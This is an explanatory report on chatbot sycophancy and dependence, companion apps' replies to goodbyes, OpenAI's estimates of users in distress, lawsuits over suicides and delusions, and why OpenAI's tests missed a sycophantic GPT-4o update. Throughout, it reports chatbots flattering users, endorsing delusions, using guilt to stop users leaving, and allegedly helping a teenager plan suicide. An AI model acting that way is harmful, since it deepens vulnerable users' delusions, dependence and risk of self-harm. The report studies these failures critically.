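
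### Flattery and the people at home

If dependence means that a chatbot displaces people, an experiment should also measure users' relationships with those people. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did this over three weeks with 1,364 US adults in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Participants in three groups had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. A fourth group had no chatbot.

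By the end, people who used the flattering version were less satisfied with their real social contacts than those who used the neutral one. Their ratings were 5.51 and 5.70 out of 7, respectively. Users of the flattering version were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family, but they spent just as much time with other people as before. Ibrahim and colleagues found a change in how people felt about their relationships, but no sign yet that the chatbot had replaced those relationships.

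Their explanation is that the chatbot changed the standard of comparison. Participants with the neutral version felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. With the flattering version, the gap was 0.13 points. The smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single flattering conversation made participants expect that explaining the same problem to a friend or relative would take more effort, and feel less need to discuss it again. A chatbot could therefore displace people without discouraging the user from seeing them, because the user has less left to talk about.

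Participants felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, though each conversation started with no record of the last. Kirk and colleagues, however, found that people felt less understood over time. The models, the questions and many of the topics differed between the studies, so it is too early to say which result is typical of ChatGPT.

The earlier paper *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025; later version in *Science*, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those with a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted it more, and their stated likelihood of using it again for similar questions was 13% higher. Trust and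 intended reuse are weaker than dependence, which the experiments did not measure directly.

Wanting to use a chatbot again after one session is a plausible first step towards dependence, but people also want to repeat things they enjoy without being dependent on them. The experiment also compared the flattering chatbot with one instructed to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified, so the difference between the groups combines the effects of flattery and criticism. Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral version to avoid this. In a further test with 1,099 people, they found that one flattering conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

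Cheng and colleagues have stronger evidence on how common the flattery is. They gave models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer wrong, and on average the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes one person who had left rubbish hanging from a tree because the park had no bins, and GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up.

### Apps that don't want you to leave

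Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai sell a relationship with a chatbot, and many earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 responses from each app.

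In five of the apps, 37.4% of the responses to a goodbye used guilt, neediness, curiosity or something similar to keep the user from leaving. The rate was 59.0% for PolyBuzz, 57.0% for Talkie, 31.0% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, the sixth app, focuses on wellness and never did this. These replies are an exception to the rule that dependence can't be detected in a single message. A simple test would catch "I exist solely for you", because it is a bad answer to a goodbye even on the first day.

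To see whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, participants stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When the chatbot said it had one more thing to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. Curiosity explained the extra time in this case, and anger helped explain why people kept writing after the more controlling replies. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. Many who continued did so out of politeness, and about three-quarters of them repeated that they were leaving.

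Staying an extra minute is far less than dependence, and De Freitas and colleagues did not follow people for weeks. Some of the tactics also made users more likely to say they would quit the app. But people in the experiment stayed longer without enjoying it, so time spent can be a misleading measure of satisfaction.

### Comfort, and the protests over GPT-4o

People who turn to chatbots for company often benefit. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, relationship-seeking chatbots lifted participants' mood more than formal ones did, though the advantage shrank over the month. In OpenAI's survey, both power users and other users said that ChatGPT helped them cope with difficult situations. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier work showing that companion chatbots can relieve loneliness, largely because people feel heard. Someone awake at three in the morning may have no friend to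 call, and in that case it is wrong to compare the chatbot with a good friend.

The trials do not show that this comfort improves health after a month. They also don't rule out an improvement for particular people, because they recruited from the general public. A benefit for the very isolated, or a serious harm, might not show up in an average over people who mostly had enough company already.

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, and OpenAI brought the model back. Users protested again when the company retired it in February 2026. These protests are better evidence of attachment than of mass dependence, and some users may only have preferred GPT-4o. A novelist may have liked its prose, for example, and an office worker may have spent months adjusting prompts to it.

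For others the loss was plainly personal, which fits earlier evidence. In OpenAI's November 2024 survey, users said that changes to ChatGPT's voice or personality would affect them, and power users reported slightly more distress at such changes. De Freitas and colleagues describe grief-like reactions when Replika removed its erotic role-play feature. But grief shows that something mattered to a person, not that it harmed them. People also grieve for their dogs. To tell whether a user was dependent, we would need to know whether GPT-4o had been taking the place of sleep, work or other people, and the protests contain little systematic evidence on that. They also can't show how common attachment was, because users who didn't care had no reason to post.

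Researchers could have used the withdrawal to answer part of the question. OpenAI chose the date, so users lost the model at a time unrelated to how their lives were going. A survey of regular users before and after might have shown whether they slept more, saw friends more or felt worse. The simultaneous arrival of GPT-5 would have complicated the comparison, but the results would still have been more informative than a count of angry posts.

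### Reminders, training and choice

None of these experiments tested ChatGPT's reminders to take a break. The reminders might well help someone like Allan Brooks, who spent most of his waking hours in one conversation. They seem badly suited to attachment that develops slowly, since Kirk and colleagues' participants became attached on five to ten minutes a day and would probably never have seen one. The case for reminders also rests on the assumption that time spent chatting causes the harm, which the OpenAI and MIT trial could not establish. OpenAI could test the reminders by showing them to a random half of consenting users and comparing the two groups' dependence a few months later.

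OpenAI has also trained ChatGPT to discourage exclusive attachment and has measured how often its models do so, but these replies only help if they change what users do. In the trial, 23% of ChatGPT's messages in the text version mentioned the value of human connection and 15% suggested social activities, both higher rates than in the voice versions. Yet text users were slightly more dependent at the same level of use. The versions differed in many other ways, so the reminders may still have helped, but they weren't enough to make text the safer option.

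There is better evidence for changing the chatbot's general manner. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the formal versions produced less attachment, and users found them just as helpful. But 15.8% of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions, so a moderately reserved chatbot looks like the sensible compromise.

Letting users choose a chatbot's manner may not protect them. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels, 54.6% preferred to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

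Developers face a similar temptation when they train models on people's ratings of single conversations. A developer using the first-session ratings from Kirk and colleagues' participants would have favoured the relationship-seeking versions, which had their 11-point lead at that stage. Ratings from the twentieth session would have given much less reason to favour those versions, but they take a month to collect.

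## How common is the harm, and is the chatbot its cause?

Stories and chat logs of people who came to harm can't show how common such harm is. OpenAI has all ChatGPT users' conversations, and in October 2025 it published estimates of how many users show signs of serious distress.

### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI estimated what share of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal intent, or strong attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the percentages into numbers of people.

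| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap because one person can show more than one kind of sign, so their sum would be too high. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new percentages. At the old rates, 900 million users would include 630,000 people in the first row and 1.35 million in each of the others. But OpenAI had warned that its estimates could change materially, and it has since changed its models and retired GPT-4o.

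These figures count users in distress, not users whom ChatGPT harmed. A user who tells ChatGPT that she is suicidal is in the second row whether she gets a good answer or a terrible one. Brooks might not be in the table at all, because the 0.07% covers possible emergencies, OpenAI classes isolated delusions as a less severe signal, and much of what he wrote was about mathematics. To estimate harm, OpenAI would need to know how often ChatGPT replied badly and what happened to the users afterwards. It reported that bad replies had become rarer, but not how common they were in ordinary use.

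Many people were in distress before they opened ChatGPT. Platformer cites an estimate by the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American charity, that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. A product with 800 million users could easily receive a million disclosures of suicidal thoughts a week without having caused any of those thoughts.

A weekly figure is also a poor guide to the yearly total. That total must be between 1.2 million people, if the same people express suicidal intent every week, and 62 million, if they are different people each week. OpenAI has not said where in that range it falls.

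### The trouble with counting rare events

OpenAI's automated system makes mistakes, and they matter more when real cases are rare. The share of users it flags is:

flagged share = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the true share of users with the problem, *s* is the share of those users that the system catches, and *f* is the share of all other users that it flags by mistake.

Suppose the true share of users with the problem is 0.02%, and the system catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. Among a million users, 200 have the problem. The system flags 180 of them and about 500 people who don't have it, for a total of 680, or roughly 0.07% of users. Almost three-quarters of the flagged users are false alarms. But if the system raised no false alarms and missed half the real cases, the same 0.07% would mean a true share of 0.14%.

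These error rates are invented, because OpenAI has not published the real ones. It does acknowledge in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. In the chat-log study of 19 people who were in serious trouble, more than a third of the messages a model flagged as violent were false alarms. The share would probably be larger among ordinary users.

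People who write a lot may also be more likely to be counted. If OpenAI counts a user after a single flagged message, and its system wrongly flags one message in 100,000, then someone who sends 100 messages in a week has about a 0.1% chance of being counted by mistake. That is higher than the published figure for psychosis and mania. The estimates are therefore good evidence that very many people bring serious problems to ChatGPT, but the exact numbers are unreliable.

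### Psychiatric records

Clinicians know more about what happened to their patients. Olsen and colleagues, who work with Østergaard, searched the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them. That is also about 0.07%, but the match with OpenAI's figure is a coincidence, since OpenAI's is a share of ChatGPT's users in a week.

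The true number among these patients is probably higher than 38. A case could appear in the records only if the patient or a relative mentioned the chatbot and a clinician wrote it down, and few clinicians had reason to ask about chatbots in the first years of ChatGPT. But a note that a patient's delusions grew while he was using ChatGPT doesn't establish that ChatGPT was the cause, because the records can't show how he would have done without it.

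A 2025 case report by Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, and his colleagues describes one patient in much more detail. She was 26 and had never been psychotic. After losing sleep and spending long sessions with ChatGPT, she came to believe that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself that she could talk to. The chatbot assured her she wasn't crazy. She improved in hospital on antipsychotic medication, then relapsed a few months later after she had stopped taking it, slept badly and gone back to the chatbot.

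Her illness returned when she went back to ChatGPT, but this is weaker evidence against the chatbot than it seems, because she was also short of sleep again and no longer had the protection of the medication. She was also taking a prescribed stimulant, which can contribute to psychosis. The report shows that psychosis can develop around a chatbot in someone who has never had it before, but it can't separate the chatbot's contribution from that of the other factors.

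### Cause, aggravation or symptom

Suppose a student is hospitalized with psychosis after a month of nightly conversations with ChatGPT. The chatbot may have caused an illness she would otherwise never have had, or it may have worsened an existing illness until she needed emergency care. Or the illness may have led to the heavy use, since people who are becoming manic often sleep little and talk a great deal, and a chatbot is available all night.

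Some cases would occur even if chatbots had no effect. If 2 people in 10,000 have a first psychotic episode each year, a plausible round figure, then 160,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would have one anyway. Many of them would have been talking to ChatGPT shortly before, and some would have been talking to it about their delusions. Even a few thousand such reports can't prove that chatbots cause psychosis.

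Families and lawyers often point out that a person had no history of mental illness. This is weaker evidence that the chatbot was the cause than it seems, because a first psychotic episode by definition has no earlier one before it. The evidence is stronger when the person also lacked the usual risk factors. Brooks, for example, was 47, which is fairly late for a first episode. But people looking back can easily miss risk factors such as family history or a period of poor sleep.

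There is better evidence that chatbots worsen existing illness. The Danish clinicians saw this happen in patients whose conditions they already knew, and chat logs contain many replies that endorse a delusion, which no psychiatrist would recommend. Illness surely also drives some of the heavy use, such as a patient writing to a chatbot for ten hours a day, but it doesn't excuse replies that tell him his imagined enemies are real.

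A useful study would have to measure symptoms and chatbot use separately, over time. Chat logs are dated, so researchers could ask patients for permission to link the logs to medical records and see whether the symptoms or the chatbot use came first. But early signs of psychosis can precede a diagnosis by months, so a sleep tracker might date their onset better than a hospital record. Researchers could also compare relapses among regular users before and after OpenAI replaced a model.

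A randomised trial would provide stronger evidence still. Researchers could recruit patients who already use a chatbot and give half of them a more protective version. If 36% of patients with the ordinary chatbot relapsed within a year and 30% with the protective one, a trial with 1,000 people in each group would probably detect the difference. The groups would have 360 and 300 relapses, a gap of 60, while chance alone would usually produce a gap of about 20.

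Showing that chatbots cause first episodes would take a far larger study. If a chatbot raised the yearly rate from 2 to 3 in 10,000, two groups of 100,000 people would have about 20 and 30 cases, a gap that chance could easily produce. Two groups of a million would be enough. Only a national health register or a company with OpenAI's user base could provide data for a comparison of that size, so researchers will probably find out much sooner whether chatbots worsen existing illness.

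### Adam Raine

Lawsuits contain some of the most detailed accounts of harm, but they have serious limits as evidence. A complaint is one side's account, written to win a case, and comes from people already convinced that a chatbot had harmed them. Its quotations from a conversation are more useful, because someone with the full transcript can check them. A case that gets far enough can also bring out internal company documents and sworn testimony that no outside researcher could obtain.

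Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in southern California, began using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024. According to PolitiFact, which saw parts of the transcripts, he was soon confiding in it, and in March he called it his only friend. It replied that his brother had met only the version of Adam that Adam let him see, and added, "And I'm still here. Still listening. Still your friend." Adam died by suicide in April 2025.

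His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025, the day OpenAI published its post about safeguards weakening in long conversations. They allege that ChatGPT became their son's closest confidant, validated his darkest thoughts, gave him information about methods and offered to help write a suicide note. They also say that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans so that his family would find it and stop him, and that the chatbot advised against it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) also reports the allegation that OpenAI had the technology to block such conversations and used it to stop requests for copyrighted material. The Raines later added a claim that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing and weakened its protections to keep users engaged.

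In its November response, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). The company said Adam had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before he started using it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also argued that he had misused ChatGPT, whose terms forbid using it for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI also blamed him for using it without a parent's consent and getting around its protections (Davies, *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager’s suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot*, 2025).

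OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the Raine family's excerpts were selective and that the company gave the court the full transcripts under seal. In a December update, OpenAI says the family chose to keep only part of them sealed. J. Eli Wade-Scott, a lawyer for the family, told PolitiFact it was disingenuous of OpenAI to shift the blame, since ChatGPT was the last thing Adam talked to.

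Much of what the two sides say could be true at once. A chatbot can recommend help 100 times and still give a disastrous answer later, and OpenAI published a similar example on the day of the suit. The total doesn't show when ChatGPT made those recommendations or what it wrote in between. If they became rarer as the months passed, that would be evidence of safeguards weakening in a real conversation. Someone with the full transcripts could check by counting the recommendations week by week.

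OpenAI's point about earlier suicidal thoughts is a good argument that ChatGPT did not create the danger, but it does little to rebut the claim that ChatGPT made the danger worse, because these safeguards are supposed to protect people who are already at risk. The misuse defence has a similar weakness. A rule against discussing self-harm may matter in court, but a suicidal teenager is unlikely to consult the terms of use, and OpenAI trains ChatGPT to respond to such users because it expects them.

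### The suits that followed

On 6 November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI in California. Four concern people who died by suicide: Zane Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti. The plaintiffs in the other three, Allan Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin, say ChatGPT damaged their mental health. Shamblin, a 23-year-old student in Texas, first used ChatGPT for homework and recipes. His family says the conversations became intensely emotional after OpenAI released GPT-4o, and that he and the chatbot told each other "I love you."

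According to the lawyers' joint petition, which accompanies San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), all of the plaintiffs, including the Raines, allege harm from GPT-4o. They say OpenAI fostered dependence through the chatbot's memory of intimate details, humanlike manners, flattery, constant availability and "algorithmic insistence on multi-turn engagement".

The petition is weak medical evidence. It attributes "AI-related delusional disorder", which is not an established diagnosis, to all eight users in nearly identical words. It also gives two different ages for Enneking and misdates the Raine suit to 2026. Nobody had tested the summaries, though these errors don't undermine the families' claims.

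In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had killed her and then himself that August. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). His own estate sued separately in federal court. Its lawyers allege that the chatbot told him he was not crazy and convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). But they also describe him as "more than ready to believe" after a divorce and a struggle with alcohol, so even by their account he was vulnerable before the conversations began. In another suit, a man who already had bipolar disorder claims that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled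 Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies about sycophantic and delusional replies, and called for better safety testing. The letter was a warning and contained no findings about individual cases. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia.

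Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight states coordinated their suits, share the same counsel and use large identical passages. The suits are therefore not eight separate investigations that reached the same result. The states' main charge is that OpenAI claimed, especially to parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful. They cite suicide, violence and delusions as examples, along with bad tax advice, the collection of children's data and AI agents that commit computer crimes. A state could conceivably win by showing that OpenAI's claims were misleading, without proving that ChatGPT made any particular person ill.

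Four more private suits were filed the same day, including one over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, says he had no history of mental health problems and that the police found no family or emotional cause. It alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek idea of living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions alone (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*).

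### Which claims depend on long conversations?

The claims about delusions and dependence mostly concern long conversations. Nobody alleges that one reply made Brooks believe in his equation or made ChatGPT Adam Raine's closest friend. The lawyers for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, two of the October plaintiffs, describe manipulation over several months. Habib's case is less clear, since his father speaks of "a few conversations" over three months, and each could have been short or long.

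Other claims would depend on a single reply. If ChatGPT gave a teenager dangerous information when he asked for it, a judge could assess that answer on its own, although the earlier conversation would show how much he had already revealed about his intentions. The claims about age checks, children's data and misleading advertising don't depend on any conversation. The number of lawsuits is therefore a poor measure of how often long conversations go wrong.

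### What the courts have decided

The rulings so far concern where and how the cases should proceed. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped twelve California cases, including Raine's, into one proceeding called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, and paused them until a judge was assigned to run it. OpenAI supported the grouping, while the Raines and the bank representing Adams's estate opposed it. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, a defence-side article, points out that coordination does not address the merits. Tech Justice Law expects its October cases to join the same proceeding. On 1 December 2026, KQED still called it an open question whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

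In April 2026, a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, let the suit by Soelberg's estate continue alongside the suit by his mother's estate. He reasoned that whether GPT-4o's encouragement of delusions caused her death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused his, but he did not answer either question. The same month, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, a San Francisco judge kept an alleged stalker's account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give his chat logs to the woman who had sued. The order was an urgent measure to protect her, but it also shows that a court can make the company produce a user's conversations.

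Of the cases covered in legal commentary, the one against Character AI over the death of a 14-year-old boy got furthest. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed claims about the chatbot's design and a failure to warn users to proceed, and the parties later settled before any ruling on the merits. Lawyers disagree about what the judge decided. Mondaq says she left open whether a chatbot is a product, while National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says she treated the chatbot as a product for these claims.

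The distinction matters because product liability law generally doesn't cover services. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in the California proceeding. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company argued, in Florida suits over a mass shooting, that ChatGPT can't be considered a product at all. If judges accept that argument, they could dismiss many of the product claims without examining whether a long conversation with ChatGPT made someone ill.

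## Why did tests before release miss these failures?

In late April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company published two accounts of what went wrong, and the second describes each check it ran before release. OpenAI has been much vaguer about why it missed slower failures, such as safeguards that weaken over hundreds of messages, so this update is the best-documented example of how a chatbot with a serious fault can pass its tests.

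The fault was easy to see. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) mentions a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists worse replies. One user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for saying so.

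### What each check showed

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times. They report that engineers made many versions of the update, each trained slightly differently, and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI eventually released the one that staff called HH.

The offline tests, which don't involve real users, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. HH generally did well on them. OpenAI later wrote that these tests were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy and that no test in its release process tracked it. The omission was odd because OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to be sycophantic.

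The safety tests could block a release, but most of them covered deliberate misuse, and others covered questions about suicide and health. The user who heard radio signals had no bad intentions and had not asked a medical question, so neither kind of test fit the conversation well. OpenAI mainly uses red teaming and its tests for catastrophic risks on its most advanced models and risky new features. It doesn't say whether HH went through either, and it had expected the update to be "fairly subtle".

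Experienced model designers also talked to the new version, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check". By OpenAI's account, this testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and some testers worried more about changes in tone and style, but some said the model felt slightly off. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH off because it pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up an internal Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, apparently before the release. If they are right, the experts had identified sycophancy as the problem, and "slightly off" understates what they knew.

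OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of its users and comparing them with users who kept the old one. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between paired replies, and patterns of use. Four employees said users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back daily.

The A/B test was the only check in which ordinary people could talk to the model at length about their own lives. If one of those conversations had gone badly wrong, OpenAI's measures would probably have counted it as a success. A man who becomes convinced that ChatGPT has recognised his genius, for example, is likely to rate it highly and return every day. Even if he gave it a thumbs-down, one bad rating among thousands of good ones would hardly change the average.

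At that point, HH had scored well and users were satisfied with it, but some experts were uneasy. OpenAI released it because of the "positive signals" from users, and a week later said this was "the wrong call".

### A partial withdrawal

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from users' reactions and its own data that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. According to Fortune, Sam Altman said on Tuesday afternoon that free users had the earlier version back and that paid users would hopefully get it later that day.

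The version of GPT‑4o that OpenAI restored was less sycophantic than the one it withdrew, but it was still sycophantic. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two accounts, described it as having "more balanced behavior". The restored version, which staff called GG, dated from late March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count it among the "last couple of" updates that Altman had called too sycophantic in a post. They report that OpenAI went back no further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, also says that the model remained sycophantic after the rollback.

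HH was public for only a few days, so it cannot explain much of the harm that families have reported. Allan Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT were in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn HH, and Etienne Brisson's relative was in hospital before HH was released. The versions they used had presumably passed the same kinds of checks, and OpenAI did not withdraw them as quickly as it withdrew HH.

OpenAI did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said it had brought the model back the previous August because some paying users preferred it and needed more time to move their work to another model. To Vima reports that OpenAI publicly attributed the retirement to low traffic, since only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. People briefed on the decision said officials had given another reason in internal meetings: they found it hard to contain the model's potential for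 harm.

### Training and testing on the same ratings

In its second account, OpenAI blames a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. The update added a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

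An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w*, each reply's total is:

total = (1 − *w*) × main score + *w* × approval score

The frank reply scores higher as long as *w* is below one third. Suppose *w* starts at zero and three changes each add 0.15 to it. Any two of them raise it to only 0.30, so the frank reply still scores higher. All three raise it to 0.45, and the flattering reply then scores higher, by 0.735 to 0.665. Engineers who tested the changes separately would have seen no problem. However, OpenAI also tested the combined model, so this explains how the fault could arise but not why the later checks missed it.

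The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it used the same kind of evidence as the training. If thumbs-up ratings push a model towards flattery, a test that counts those ratings will record the flattery as an improvement. OpenAI needed a measure that could fall when approval rose, such as a score for whether the model warns users about bad plans.

User approval had shaped GPT-4o from the beginning. The Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025; reposted by Low, 2025, as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*) describes a method that staff called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. People who worked on GPT-4o said that early versions trained heavily this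 way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people compare two models' replies and pick the one they like.

A choice between two replies records what someone liked a few seconds after reading them, but it can't show whether the advice worked out or whether the user still believed it a month later. OpenAI conceded part of this in its first account, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That would help with advice that soon proves wrong, but it would protect less against dependence or delusion, because a person can be satisfied with either for months.

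### What 1,000 opening messages can't show

Even a good test of sycophancy would tell OpenAI little about long conversations if it used only opening messages. The reason is partly arithmetic. If a chatbot's reply at turn *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ, and each failure is independent of the others, then the chance of at least one failure in *n* replies is:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

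In a hypothetical example with invented failure rates, one chatbot fails in 0.1% of its replies at every point in a conversation. A second chatbot starts at the same rate, but its failure rate rises evenly to 1% by the 200th reply.

| Invented failure rate | Expected failures in 1,000 opening messages | Chance of a failure within 7 replies | Chance of a failure within 200 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
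| 0.1% throughout | 1 | 0.7% | 18% |
| Rising from 0.1% to 1% | 1 | 0.8% | 67% |

A test with 1,000 opening messages can't distinguish these chatbots, because they behave identically on the first reply. It also has a 37% chance of finding no failure in either of them. A million opening messages would measure the 0.1% failure rate precisely but would not detect the rise in later replies.

Testing slightly longer conversations hardly helps. In 1,000 conversations of seven turns, about 7 would contain a failure with the first chatbot and about 8 with the second, a difference that chance could easily produce. Twenty conversations of 200 turns would usually be enough to tell the chatbots apart, since about 4 would contain a failure with the first and 13 with the second. But the model would have to process about 400,000 turns' worth of text, compared with 1,000 for the opening messages.

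The upper rate of 1% is plausible. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that its newer models followed safety policies in roughly 99% of replies in extended simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. But not every policy breach is dangerous, and most conversations aren't about self-harm. The rate can also fall as a conversation goes on, because some models become more careful.

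The least realistic assumption is that failures are independent. In the chat logs of people who came to harm, a delusional reply by the chatbot made its next one more likely to be delusional, so failures probably cluster. Suppose a chatbot fails in 10% of its replies in one conversation out of every hundred, and never in the rest. Its average failure rate is still 0.1%, and we would still expect one failure in a test of 1,000 opening messages. But only about 1% of 200-turn conversations would contain a failure, instead of 18%, and each of those would contain about 20. Repeated failures within one conversation are closer to what happened to Brooks, and an average failure rate would not show them.

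Any such rate also applies only to the version the developer tested. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that a model accessed through the same API reversed its behaviour completely within two months. The red teamers who examined GPT-4o in spring 2024 could not have known how it would behave a year later.

### Harm without a failed reply

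The formula counts each reply as either a failure or not, but some harm comes from a series of replies that are each acceptable. Suppose a man shows a chatbot an email from his business partner every evening and asks whether it is rude. Each time, the chatbot says it sounds a little dismissive, which is a defensible reading. After two months he has sixty such answers and has stopped speaking to his partner. A grader who saw the replies separately might pass all sixty. The calculated chance of a failure would then be zero, however many turns the test included. A grader would have to read the whole sequence to notice that the chatbot had never suggested asking the partner what he meant.

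Users also change during a conversation, partly because of the chatbot's replies. Brooks began with thought experiments, and eventually ChatGPT advised him to warn national security agencies about his formula. A tester writing messages in advance would probably not think of the questions he was asking by then. If they did, and sent one as an opening message, the model might well flag it as strange, but Brooks sent his after a long series of replies that had made the idea seem normal. Tests that use only opening messages therefore show how the model responds to people it has not yet influenced.

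OpenAI's expert testers couldn't easily fill this gap either. They knew they were testing a product, and presumably had no personal stake in whether it called them brilliant. Some of them did recognise flattery, but they couldn't learn from a few hours of professional conversation how it would affect a lonely person over three weeks.

### Were decisions to blame?

These limits don't explain the release of HH. Its fault showed in single replies to short questions, so a single-turn test for sycophancy would probably have caught it. Such tests already existed. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and Georgetown Law points to two public sets of test questions. OpenAI was working on its own test but had not finished it. The company's experts had warned it, but it released the update anyway.

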